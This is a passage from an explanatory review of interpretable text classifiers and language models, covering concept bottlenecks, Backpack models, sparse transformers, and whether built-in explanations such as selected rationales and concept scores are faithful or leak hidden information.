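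Masking tests favour occlusion and beam search, but Madsen and colleagues consider that advantage legitimate because their model has learned what a mask means. They couldn't measure how much the training improved faithfulness, because their test isn't valid on a model without it. The same training should work on DistilBERT, which also learned to fill in masked words before fine-tuning, but they tested only RoBERTa.

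### Distractor Erasure Tuning

Training on random masks prepares a model for every possible deletion. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, prepare it only for the deletion of unimportant parts, which they call distractors. Their explanation is the smallest part of the input that preserves the model's output:

$$\min_{m}\|m\|_0\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\bigl\|f\bigl(m\odot x+(1-m)\odot q\bigr)-f(x)\bigr\|_1\le\epsilon$$

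The mask *m* has a 1 for each feature it keeps, ‖*m*‖₀ counts those features, *q* supplies replacements for the rest, and ε is the allowed change in the output. In an ordinary model, the replacements themselves may change the output, and the search will then keep features that don't matter.

Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET) makes a copy of the original model and alternates between two steps. It shrinks the masks on the training inputs, and it fine-tunes the copy with the loss

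$$\mathcal{L}=\|f_{\text{copy}}(x)-f_{\text{copy}}(x_m)\|_1+\lambda\,\|f_{\text{original}}(x)-f_{\text{copy}}(x)\|_1$$

where *x*<sub>m</sub> is the masked input. The first term trains the copy to ignore what the mask removes. The second is a form of distillation, with a student of the same size as its teacher.

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET only on image classifiers. In one experiment, they added a faint patch of noise to every chest X-ray labelled normal. When they moved the patch to the pneumonia images, accuracy dropped from 100% to 0%, which confirmed that the model relied on it. DiET's masks overlapped with the patch by 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of four gradient-based methods reached 0.53, and the others stayed below 0.05. On images of digits among distracting marks, DiET scored 0.461 and a B-cos network scored 0.465, but they could not train the B-cos network successfully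 on the X-rays.

The copies predicted the same class as the originals for at least 99.5% of complete images. Bhalla and colleagues also deliberately altered some X-ray classifiers to make their gradients meaningless without changing their accuracy. On these classifiers, DiET's overlap fell to 0.63, and the best competing method's fell to 0.004.

They prove that such masks recover exactly the informative part of the input, but only for an ideal classifier and for data without redundant evidence. Reviews usually contain redundant evidence. If "dull" and "lifeless" are each enough to classify a review as negative, the smallest sufficient mask keeps one and discards the other as a distractor. Training could then teach the copy to ignore the discarded word, even if the original model used both.

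Bhalla and colleagues claim that training on many random masks lowers accuracy, but Madsen and colleagues found no loss. Both may be right, because they used different data and Madsen and colleagues left half of each batch unmasked.

### Built-in, or post-hoc on a prepared model?

A select-then-predict model clearly has a built-in explanation if the test is whether changing the explanation changes the output, because replacing the selected words changes the predictor's input.

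B-cos is a less clear case because the network never computes a separate contribution for each word when computing the logit. The analyst obtains the scores afterwards by multiplying the layers' matrices together. But those matrices all come from the network's actual computation, and Böhle and colleagues call the explanations inherent to the model because they train it to be explainable by this calculation.

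Masked fine-tuning and DiET do not pass the test, because the classifier produces its output without using the attribution or the mask. Their explanations are post-hoc, although developers have trained the model to suit them. Madsen and colleagues call their model only "indirectly" inherently explainable, since it lets users measure an explanation's faithfulness and search for a better one. In a position paper with Lakkaraju, they place both approaches outside the two traditional camps. They warn that the training objective may capture faithfulness imperfectly and that its benefits may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

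Preparing a model for deletion tests also changes which model the explanation describes. A company that fine-tunes its DistilBERT again on masked reviews gets a new classifier, and the deletion tests are valid for that one. If the company keeps classifying reviews with the old model and uses the new one only for explanations, the new one is a surrogate for the old one, even if the two agree on almost every review.

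## Which architectures explain predictions through concepts, word senses or sparse circuits?

A word score can show that "$60" counted against a restaurant, but not that the model classed the meal as overpriced. Some designers therefore build networks with readable parts other than words. Concept bottleneck models make predictions from named concepts, Backpack models add up fixed word senses, and weight-sparse transformers have so few connections that an analyst can trace the ones a task uses. In most of these designs, an ordinary transformer still performs part of the computation, and people can't read that part.

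### Concept bottlenecks

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. It makes a prediction in two steps:

$$c=\phi(x),\qquad \ell_y=\sum_i w_{yi}\,c_i+b_y$$

The neural network φ turns the input *x* into a list of activations *c*, one for each named concept. A linear layer then computes the logit ℓ for class *y* as a sum of the activations, each multiplied by a weight *w*, plus a constant *b*. Training compares the activations with concept labels and the prediction with the correct answer.

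A strict bottleneck discards any evidence that the list of concepts doesn't cover, which often lowers accuracy. Hybrid versions keep that evidence in a side channel without names, so the logit becomes a sum of concept contributions and a remainder. Suppose a classifier reads a review that praises the lobster and complains about the bill, and a positive logit means a favourable review:

| Term | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
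|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced | 0.9 | −3 | −2.7 |
| Amazing flavours | 0.8 | +2 | +1.6 |
| Generous portions | 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Remainder | n/a | n/a | +0.2 |
| Logit | | | −0.4 |

The price decided the verdict, since setting "overpriced" to zero raises the logit by exactly 2.7, to 2.3, and makes the verdict favourable. This effect can be calculated exactly because nothing else in the sum depends on that activation. Deleting the complaint from the text could have a different effect, because φ would run again and could alter every activation.

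The table doesn't show which words activated "overpriced", because φ is a black box. An analyst can apply a token attribution method to the concept's activation instead of the logit, but the resulting explanation is post-hoc.

### CB-LLM

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built a text classifier of this kind, called CB-LLM, without asking people to label any concepts:

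1. ChatGPT lists concepts typical of each class. The lists have 208 concepts for single-sentence film reviews and 476 for DBpedia, a dataset with 14 classes.
2. A sentence-embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, scores the similarity between each concept and each training text.
3. A correction sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept comes from the list for a different class than the text's label.
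4. A pretrained language model, with an added layer of one unit per concept, learns to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A linear layer learns to predict the class from the positive activations. A penalty pushes most of its weights to zero, so that each class depends on few concepts.

This classifier has no side channel. The table compares its accuracy with that of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa, the model it starts from.

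| | SST-2 | Yelp reviews | News topics | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without the correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| CB-LLM | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

CB-LLM scores within 0.6 points of the black-box model on all four datasets, two of which are about sentiment. The same steps should work starting from DistilBERT.

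But the correction in step 3 uses each review's correct label. "Overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, so a positive review that complains about the price gets a score of zero for that concept in training. The unit may therefore learn to detect negative reviews as well as high prices, a problem known as concept leakage. The correction raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, and some of that gain may come from leakage.

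Sun and colleagues also asked crowd workers how well each concept's name matched the texts that activated it most. CB-LLM's names averaged 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for a system modelled on earlier concept bottlenecks. This is useful evidence that the names fit the units. In a second test, workers compared the two systems' explanations of single predictions. They preferred CB-LLM's about half the time and were undecided in some of the other cases. Sun and colleagues call this a test of faithfulness, but it measures how plausible the explanations seem to people.

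In the most informative experiment, removing the "overpriced" concept from the Yelp classifier changed its predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model labelled 79% of these reviews as complaining about high prices. In the other 21%, either the concept unit had responded to something else or the language model missed the complaint. An analyst couldn't do this with word scores, because reviewers can complain about prices without using the word "overpriced", while switching off the concept covers all the wordings that activate it.

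Text generation needs a side channel, because a short list of concepts can't determine the next word. But the network may learn to send everything through the side channel and ignore the concepts. To prevent this in their generator, which is based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Sun and colleagues trained a small linear classifier to detect the concepts in the side channel's output. At the same time, they trained the side channel to produce output in which the classifier couldn't detect them.

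Sun and colleagues then set one concept's activation to 100 and the others to 0, and checked whether the generated text fitted the chosen concept. It did so 85% of the time for news topics, compared with 52% without the training against leakage, and 76% of the time for DBpedia, compared with 21%. CB-LLM's text was somewhat less fluent than that of an ordinary fine-tuned Llama. Its perplexity, which here measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, was 13.0 on Yelp, compared with 6.6 for Llama, and was also worse on two of the other three datasets. They regard such differences as small, since incoherent text scores around 500.

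The news generator has only four named concepts: world, sport, business and technology. They can explain why a text is about sport, but not most of its word choices.

### Steerling-8B's concepts

Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs described in August 2026, has 33,732 named concepts. The company built the model, serves it through a product called Clarity and promotes this way of training models. It also ran all the experiments in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, so the results don't come from a neutral party.

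No suitable list of concepts existed, so the company produced one from text:

1. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, and a language model tagged each passage with words and phrases for its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model named the rest, and the company merged near-duplicates.
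3. A smaller model learned to assign the resulting concepts to new passages, then labelled the 11 billion passages of the training data.

In a test of the library's concept names, people first saw only the words most characteristic of a concept. In 55% of responses they said the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they called them incoherent. People then rated possible names for 34 of these word lists. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. The library's names are therefore about as good as people's own, though not every concept is clear.

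The automatic labels from which Steerling-8B learned its concepts are less reliable. A language model rated the labelling model's labels on passages held out of its training, and gave them an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present".

### The additive concept layer

The concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the step that calculates logits. It splits the transformer's final vector *h* into three parts:

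$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

Each named concept *i* has a fixed vector *K*<sub>i</sub> and an activation *k*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. The second sum covers 101,196 further concepts, which the model learned without labels. The remainder ε is whatever is left of *h*. Multiplying each part by the output vector *W*<sub>y</sub> for a token *y* splits that token's logit in the same way:

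$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,K_i^{\top}W_y+\sum_j u_j\,U_j^{\top}W_y+\varepsilon^{\top}W_y$$

After the later stages of training, at most 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts take part in each prediction.

A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which token. Training therefore compares the label with the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

$$k^{\text{passage}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_t)$$

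If its activations at three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, this probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. Further losses train the unlabelled concepts to capture what the named ones miss without duplicating them. Training also randomly drops the remainder so that the model relies on it less.

The three parts add up exactly because the remainder is defined by subtraction. They would add up even if the concepts were meaningless, so the size of each part matters more than the exact total. Guide Labs measures the share of the concepts by comparing absolute values:

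$$\frac{|\text{named}|+|\text{unlabelled}|}{|\text{named}|+|\text{unlabelled}|+|\text{remainder}|}$$

This share is 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% for the instruction-following version, with the remainder contributing the other 12.4% and 10.7%. But the explained share includes unlabelled concepts. If the named concepts add 2 to a logit, the unlabelled ones 5 and the remainder 1, the share is 7/8, or 87.5%, but the named concepts contribute only a quarter of the total. The reported share is therefore an upper limit on how much of the logit a user can read in words from the concept library.

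The remainder also contributes to the model's accuracy. Guide Labs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without it. On HellaSwag, where a model must choose the sensible continuation of a text from four options, accuracy was about 36% with the remainder and 31% without. Guessing would give 25%, so training without the remainder cut the model's margin over chance by almost half.

Another test measures how well the concept vectors match their names. For each named concept, a language model rated how well the name fits the tokens that the concept makes most probable. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 out of 5. The match depends on keeping the concepts tied to their labels in training, which the training method does by replacing some of the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones. When this replacement was phased out in training a smaller model, the model's rating stalled near 2.6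 instead of reaching 3.7.

### Masks and three kinds of attribution

Steerling-8B is trained to restore a random share of tokens hidden by masks. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 mask tokens, fills in the one it is most confident about, and repeats until the block is complete, so it doesn't write strictly from left to right. Each prediction can use every position in the current block and in earlier blocks, but not later ones. Because training included masks from the start, masked inputs resemble the model's training data, as they do for a classifier fine-tuned on masked text.

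Guide Labs had to adjust its masking. At first, it gradually raised the typical share of hidden tokens from 20% to 80%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the middle of the run and then fell by about a quarter. A further training stage, with evenly distributed shares of hidden tokens and better data, raised accuracy from 29.8% to 46.4%.

For any passage that Steerling-8B generates, a user can ask for three kinds of attribution:

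- **Input tokens.** Integrated gradients score the words of the prompt, with the mask token as the baseline.
- **Concepts.** The contributions in the logit formula, added up over the passage, rank the concepts behind it.
- **Training data.** A search returns the passages from the training data that most resemble the output.

Only the concept scores are built in. The scores for input tokens come from a post-hoc method applied to a model prepared for it. Guide Labs says the path from the mask to the actual word passes through states the model was trained on, but training included only the two endpoints, never blends of a mask and a word.

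Steerling-8B's search for training data is less directly tied to the model's computation. A small network translates the model's internal vector into the format of a different model, which had indexed the training passages. Guide Labs doesn't claim that the retrieved passages caused the output, but unlike scores for the words in the prompt, they can help a user check where a statement might come from.

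A user can also change the output by adding a concept's vector to the network's internal vectors, which should make the text express that concept. In a late version from the first stage of training, this failed for roughly a third of concepts, whose activation stayed near zero however strongly Guide Labs added the vector. After Guide Labs trained the model to respond to the added vectors, the combined score for expressing the concept and writing fluently rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2 over 72 concepts. That is about the same as the 1.16 that the earlier version scored when the prompt named and described the concept.

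### Does the concept layer make the model worse?

To measure the cost of the concept layer, Guide Labs trained ordinary left-to-right models and masked ones, each with and without the layer, at up to nine sizes from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. It compared models that used the same amount of compute. Loss on new text falls roughly as a power of compute, and the fitted exponents were:

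| Type of model | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Masked | −0.053 | −0.072 |

The exponents don't quite support Guide Labs' conclusion that the layer imposes a small, fixed performance penalty that doesn't grow with scale. A more negative exponent means that loss falls faster, so if the trend continued, models with concepts would keep improving relative to those without. The company attributes the difference in exponents mainly to the smallest models, where the large concept library is a burden. The layer makes up about 89% of all parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B. It is reasonable to expect the burden to shrink as models grow, but a trend distorted by the smallest models is weak evidence about how larger ones will perform.

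The experiment also covers a narrower range of compute than the "three orders of magnitude" that Guide Labs cites. The compute budgets for models with concepts ran from 10<sup>19</sup> to about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, a factor of 31. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more than the largest of these budgets, but the company didn't train an otherwise identical model without the concept layer, so nobody has measured how much the layer reduces performance at that size.

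Steerling-8B does confirm that the trend with concepts is fairly predictable. Extrapolating from the small models gave a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The share of the output that passes through concepts also rose with compute among the small models. Extrapolating that trend gave 91.5% for Steerling-8B, slightly above the actual 87.6%.

Guide Labs compared the finished model with open models of similar size. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on six for the versions tuned to follow instructions.

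| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | n/a |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models used 2 to 16 times as much compute and average 57.8, which puts Steerling-8B about 6 points, or 11%, behind. The other instruction-tuned models average 45.4, and Steerling-8B's instruction-tuned version is about 12 points, or 26%, behind. Less compute probably explains part of both gaps, but the models also differ in training data and method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer. The other models date from 2023 to early 2025, and current models of this size are probably further ahead.

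Steerling-8B shows that a concept layer can work in a general text generator with billions of parameters. The 32-layer transformer that produces *h* is still as hard to interpret as any other, and Guide Labs doesn't claim otherwise.

### Prototype classifiers

A prototype classifier makes predictions by comparing the input with typical cases, called prototypes, that it learned from the training data. It measures how similar the input is to each prototype and adds up the similarities with a weight for each class. For example, it might classify a film review as negative because the review's vector is close to a prototype surrounded by training reviews that express boredom. The user can see which past cases the model treats as similar, and can object that the resemblance is superficial. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes PRISM, an example from 2026, which forms each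 prediction from a small number of prototypes with weights that are never negative. Each prototype is tied to a group of similar training examples. The prototypes are used to compute the output, unlike the passages that Steerling-8B retrieves. The network that turns a text into a vector remains opaque, and it determines which texts count as similar.

### Backpack models

Concept bottlenecks need a list of concepts and labels for them. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, avoided both by giving every word in the vocabulary several sense vectors, which the model learns from ordinary text. A word's sense vectors are the same in every sentence. To predict the next word at position *i*, the model adds up the senses of all the words so far:

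$$o_i=\sum_{j}\sum_{s=1}^{16}\alpha_{sij}\,C(x_j)_s,\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}(E\,o_i)$$

*C*(*x*<sub>j</sub>)<sub>s</sub> is sense *s* of word *j*, and the weight α sets how much that sense counts in this context. The matrix *E* turns the sum into logits. The weights are never negative, and for each sense they add up to 1 over the words in the text.

Because the last step is linear, an analyst can multiply any sense vector by *E* and list the words it makes more probable. For "science", one sense makes "fiction" and "denial" more probable, another "replication" and "citation", and a third "settled". The senses reflect how people use the word rather than its dictionary definitions, and a person still has to interpret each list.

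The weights are the opaque part, since an ordinary transformer calculates them from the whole text. In the earlier example, "bad" alone scored −2 and "not bad" scored 1. Suppose the senses of "not" add nothing to the score, while "bad" has one sense that adds −3 and another that adds +1. When "bad" stands alone, both senses get full weight, which gives −2. In "not bad", the transformer can move the first sense's weight from "bad" to "not", which leaves only the +1. The user can see that the unfavourable sense of "bad" has dropped out, but the sum doesn't show why the weight moved, because "not" contributes 0 even though it caused the change.

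Hewitt and colleagues compared their largest Backpack, which has 170 million parameters, with a standard transformer of 124 million, the same size as the transformer that sets the Backpack's weights. Perplexity on new web text, where lower is better, was 20.1 for the Backpack and 20.2 for the standard transformer. The Backpack was better at predicting the last word of a passage (37.5% against 34.9%) but worse on a test of grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). It therefore needed over a third more parameters for roughly the same performance, and took longer to train. In a smaller Backpack, increasing the number of senses per word from one to sixteen lowered perplexity from 38.6 to 26.0.

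Fixed senses show what a word can contribute in any sentence, which a word score for one sentence cannot do. An edit to a sense also applies in every sentence. Hewitt and colleagues altered the senses of "MacBook" to link it with the company HP, and the model then wrote about the computer as an HP product. They also found that words for jobs, such as "CEO" and "nurse", tend to have a sense that carries gender stereotypes. Shrinking that sense greatly reduced the gap between how often the model predicted "he" and "she", though they tested this only in a limited setting.

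### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer, a layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights, and almost all of them affect the result a little. If each unit kept only four connections, 4,000 weights would remain, and an analyst could follow them one at a time. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most weights forced to zero. This training also makes the internal vectors sparser, so fewer units are active at once.

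To find the circuit for each of several simple tasks, the researchers pruned away the parts of a model that the task didn't need. They did this in a sparse model and in a dense one, meaning an ordinary model without forced zeros, that predicted general text about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient. A circuit's size depends partly on how closely it has to match the full model, because the researchers could make circuits as accurate as they liked by including more connections.

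A circuit can show the steps between the words and the output. In principle, an analyst could use it to see how "not" changes the effect of "bad", which a word score or a Backpack's sum doesn't show.

Comparing sparse and dense models that predict text equally well hides the extra size and compute that sparsity requires. A network with most of its weights at zero can store less than a dense one of the same width, so it generally has to be wider to perform as well. The wider network also takes more compute to train and run, because standard processors multiply whole blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that these models retain only "some language modeling capability". Gao and colleagues similarly warn that strong sparsity can complicate training and make models less expressive or robust.

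Unlike a concept bottleneck, a sparse model also doesn't provide an explanation with each prediction. An analyst has to choose a task, prune the model and work out what the remaining units do. This interpretation is post-hoc, even though the parts of the circuit are built into the model.

This approach may eventually help with models that already exist. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their internal vectors. Text prediction had to keep working when some layers came from one model and some from the other. A developer might try the same with DistilBERT. The sparse model would still be a surrogate, but it would have to match DistilBERT's internal vectors as well as its outputs, a stricter requirement than LIME or an ordinary distilled student has to meet.

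*Individual Parameters* tests whether single weights have a meaning. It covers a sparse model trained on computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models passed its two checks, far more than in the dense models. The study also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, so its overall share of interpretable weights is higher than the share of non-zero weights it explains. A weight can belong to several circuits and do something different in each, so a description that is accurate on one kind of text may be wrong on another.

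## Are built-in explanations always faithful?

Built-in explanations are not always faithful. Designers can make a model's prediction depend on a readable quantity, but that quantity may not mean what its name suggests, and most of the prediction may depend on something else. Experiments have found both problems in models that select words and in models that use concepts.

### Five conditions for faithfulness

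*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets five conditions that a model must meet to count as inherently interpretable:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The explained quantity is part of the computation that produces the output |
| Agreement | The explanation correctly predicts how the output changes when someone changes the quantity |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for changes of that kind |
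| Interpretation | The quantity's description matches what it encodes |
| Coverage | The explained quantities account for a large enough share of the prediction, and users can see the size of the rest |

Nativeness, agreement and validity concern whether the quantity affects the output in the way the explanation implies. Interpretation and coverage concern whether a reader learns from the explanation what the quantity encodes and how much of the prediction it explains.

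Agreement compares two changes in a logit, the observed change Δℓ and the change Δ̂ℓ that the explanation predicts:

$$|\Delta\ell_y-\hat{\Delta}\ell_y|\le\xi$$

In the restaurant review from the previous section, setting "overpriced" to zero has exactly the effect that its contribution of −2.7 predicts. But even when contributions add up exactly to the output, they don't always predict the effect of deleting an input. In the B-cos example, deleting an input with a score of 0 raised the output by 1.2.

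An explanation can also identify the correct cause but label it misleadingly. Guide Labs gives the example of a quantity named "sports" that also encodes gender. The explanation correctly predicts the effect of removing the quantity, but a user who reads "sports" can't tell that gender affected the result.

The definition leaves the permitted error ξ and the required coverage open, so the same model can qualify if the required coverage is 80% and fail if it is 95%. It also doesn't address how the network computes the concepts. A network might detect "overpriced" from complaints about the bill or from the names of expensive restaurants. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that earlier researchers used saliency maps to show that even accurate concept networks can rely on features unrelated to the concept. Saliency maps are post-hoc explanations,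 so using them to check how a self-explaining model computes its concepts raises the usual doubts about post-hoc methods.

### Selectors that signal the answer

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the words that the selector passes on. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes how these words can still fail to show the reasons for a prediction. Suppose the selector contains an ordinary classifier that reads the whole review. The selector passes on the first word if the classifier's verdict is positive and the first two if it is negative. For "a dull, lifeless film", the rationale is "a dull", and the predictor only needs to count the words to label the review negative.

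A user would soon notice that trick, but a less obvious one would work too. The selector could classify the input by any method, then pass on the three most positive or most negative words to match its classification. A developer could even distil the hidden classifier and the word picker into one network, which would look like any other selector.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, add a case in which the predictor does read the selected words. A review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting, but the reviewer is "disappointed" that it is so short. The selector reaches a negative verdict because of the word "Iran" but passes on "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same verdict. The rationale therefore makes a prejudiced verdict look like an innocent mistake.

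To test whether real selectors might send signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict each model's output from only the positions of the selected words. The table shows the network's accuracy.

| Task | Chance | Lei and colleagues' model | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence reviews | 50.0% | 59.7% | 52.2% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 50.0% | 69.1% | 54.2% |
| News topics | 25.0% | 41.4% | 35.4% |
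| Results of medical trials | 33.3% | 33.5% | 38.9% |

Positions therefore carry some information about the prediction, even in FRESH, which trains its parts separately. But a selector that simply picks relevant words could produce the same result. If negative reviews tend to put their verdict at the end, it will choose later words in them. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the test doesn't prove that the predictor uses the positions.

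*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows with images that built-in explanations can be unfaithful. It tests L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together. When the selector could pass on only one pixel of a handwritten digit, the predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. An independent evaluator, trained on random subsets of the pixels, identified only 11.4% from the same selections, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The pixel's value was almost useless, so the selector must have encoded the digit in the pixel's position. Another method, INVASE, selected more pixels, and its accuracy fell from 93.1% with its own predictor to 50.3% with the independent evaluator.

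Jethani and colleagues also proved that signalling can be the best strategy under the training objective. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, a model that is penalized for each selected feature does best by selecting at most one. Real reviews don't fully determine their labels, and training rarely reaches the optimum, but the length penalty that keeps rationales readable also rewards signalling.

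The same objective can lead the selector to leave out words that determine which parts of the text matter. Suppose the word "sequel" means that only the second half of a review matters. The selector can use "sequel" to choose the second half, then pass on that half without the word itself. In artificial data with a feature of this kind, the jointly trained methods selected the feature between 24% and 62% of the time, although it mattered in every case.

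Hidden signalling comes from training the selector and predictor together. Methods like L2X can also explain an existing model, so post-hoc explanations can have the same problem. Retraining a model on the selected features, as in the ROAR test, wouldn't expose it, because the new model could learn the same code.

### Can developers prevent signalling?

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor only on random subsets of the input, so it cannot learn a code from the selector. REAL-X selected the directing feature every time in the artificial data. On the digits, its accuracy was 93.8%, and the independent evaluator reached 86.7% from the same selections. That is a large improvement on L2X, but the remaining gap between predictor and evaluator suggests that the selector still learned to exploit quirks of its own predictor. A model that saw whole images reached 97.8%. *Local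 Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) reports no known earlier method of this type that could guarantee selections free of hidden information.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order of the steps, so that prediction comes before word selection. A classifier first makes a prediction from the whole text, and a selector then looks for words from which the same classifier makes the same prediction. The selected words can't signal the prediction to the classifier, because it has already made it, and accuracy doesn't fall. The classifier does need training on partial texts, as in masked fine-tuning. But selecting the words afterwards makes the explanation post-hoc instead of built-in. The words are enough to support the prediction, yet the classifier may have relied on others.

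Even a selector that sends no signals is a black box. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film reviews with near-synonyms. When the prediction stayed the same, the rationale still changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for another. In the less stable model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing. The sample is too small to rule out a modest understanding of the selectors, but the students clearly couldn't predict them well.

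### Concept scores that carry extra information

Most concept bottlenecks are "soft", meaning they pass on a number for each concept instead of a yes or no. Concept leakage is possible because the exact number can carry information beyond the named concept.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez illustrate this in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* with cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. A concept network could give cats 0.95 for "fur" and 0.90 for "tail", and give dogs 0.90 for "fur" and 0.95 for "tail". The final layer can then separate cats from dogs by checking which number is larger, even though neither concept distinguishes them.

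*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid\hat c,c)$$

where *y* is the class, *c* the yes-or-no concepts, *ĉ* the soft scores and *H* the remaining uncertainty about the class. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the yes-or-no concepts leave one bit of uncertainty and the soft scores leave none, so the leakage is one bit.

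Leakage can occur even when the concept network is trained without any information about the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", in images of digits that contained no fours or fives. They then froze it and trained a second network to decide from its two scores whether each digit was odd or even. Since the correct answer to both concepts was always "no", accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The scores reflected how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, which helped the second network tell odd digits from even ones.

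Joint training makes leakage worse when a concept is missing. In another experiment, the correct label was "yes" if at least two of three numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. The label depends on the third number only when those two have different signs, so the two concepts alone allow at most 75% accuracy. (The paper puts the limit at about 83%, which is too high.) The jointly trained model exceeded 90%, so its two scores must have carried information about the third number.

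### Hard concepts

The most direct remedy is to pass on only yes or no. Havasi and colleagues compared such "hard" bottlenecks with soft ones on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour:

| Model | All 112 concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, trained jointly with little weight on concepts | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, concept network trained first | 46.1% | 73.9% |
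| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each concept predicted from the earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The 0.1% looks worse than it is, because one error among the 112 concepts counts as a failure. If errors were independent, a model that got 6% of the concepts wrong would score about 0.1%. Havasi and colleagues' intervention test is more informative. They replaced the predicted concepts with the correct ones, which should improve the prediction of the species. Accuracy rose for the hard models but fell for the soft models whose final layer had learned from predicted scores, because the correction erased the hidden information those models depended on.

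The best hard model nearly matched the soft models' accuracy here, but the concepts in this dataset were enough to identify the species. Predicting concepts in sequence also takes more computation. On a simpler task with hospital records, one pass through the training data took 173 seconds instead of 24.

Hard yes-or-no values prevent concept scores from carrying hidden extra information, but they don't show that the concepts are meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues created yes-or-no concepts by dividing the space of possible images at random. A network using 100 of these meaningless concepts could tell odd digits from even ones with 78% accuracy. Good accuracy through a bottleneck is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons with sensible concepts, especially if the bottleneck has many of them. CB-LLM uses hundreds of concepts, and its final layer receives soft scores.

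*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a better check, which shuffles the concept labels among the training examples and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the inputs or classes, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. An image model called LF-CBM, which also learns its concepts without human labels, leaked strongly in this test. Running the same test on CB-LLM would show how much its accuracy depends on what its concepts mean.

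### Is leakage always harmful?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. Concept lists are rarely complete, and a strict bottleneck without "scales" as a concept may be unable to recognise reptiles. A leaky model can stay accurate and still respond properly when a user corrects a concept, provided training also rewards correct predictions from corrected concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that no bottleneck with missing concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not.

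Leaky models make fewer mistakes than strict bottlenecks with missing concepts. That is a good reason to use them, but a weaker reason to trust their explanations, because only a strict bottleneck limits the final layer to the named concepts. In a leaky model, "overpriced" may contribute −2.7 partly because its score also encodes complaints about the service. The model may respond correctly when a user sets "overpriced" to "no", but that doesn't reveal what the original score contained.

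### Side channels that bypass the concepts

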